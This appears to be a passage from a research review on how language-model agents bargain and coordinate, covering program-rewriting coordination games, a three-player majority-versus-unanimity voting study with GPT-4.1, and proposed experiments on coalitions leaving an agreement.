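Agents that read one another's code have had even less reason to break an agreement in experiments. Lin and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite a program in response to another player's program. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Such games mainly require players to find a good joint plan, so success does not show that the programs could hold a group together when some members would gain by leaving.

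### Two against one

A majority vote gives two players a reason to act against a third. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three representatives, all played by the same model, choose between a plan and a fallback. One of them makes a single final offer, and then all three vote. GPT-4.1 played 18 of these games, each under both majority rule and unanimity. In the study, a *harmful exclusion* occurs when the group adopts a plan that gives someone less than the fallback would.

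Under majority rule, two representatives can impose a plan that harms another. Under unanimity, that plan can pass only if the victim votes for it, but one mistaken or stubborn vote can also block a plan that would help everyone. The excluded player cannot make a counter-offer to one of the winners, so the design leaves out what makes majority coalitions unstable in theory.

No published experiment seems to let language models plan a joint departure from an agreement or renegotiate a binding one, though one may have gone unnoticed. Wyse and colleagues list coalition formation and renegotiation among the subjects for future work. The game of the three partners who can stay in their firm or leave would be a simple place to start, since any two of them gain by leaving together. Researchers could vary whether the partners can send private messages, whether the two who leave can sign a contract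 with each other, and whether all three can change the terms.
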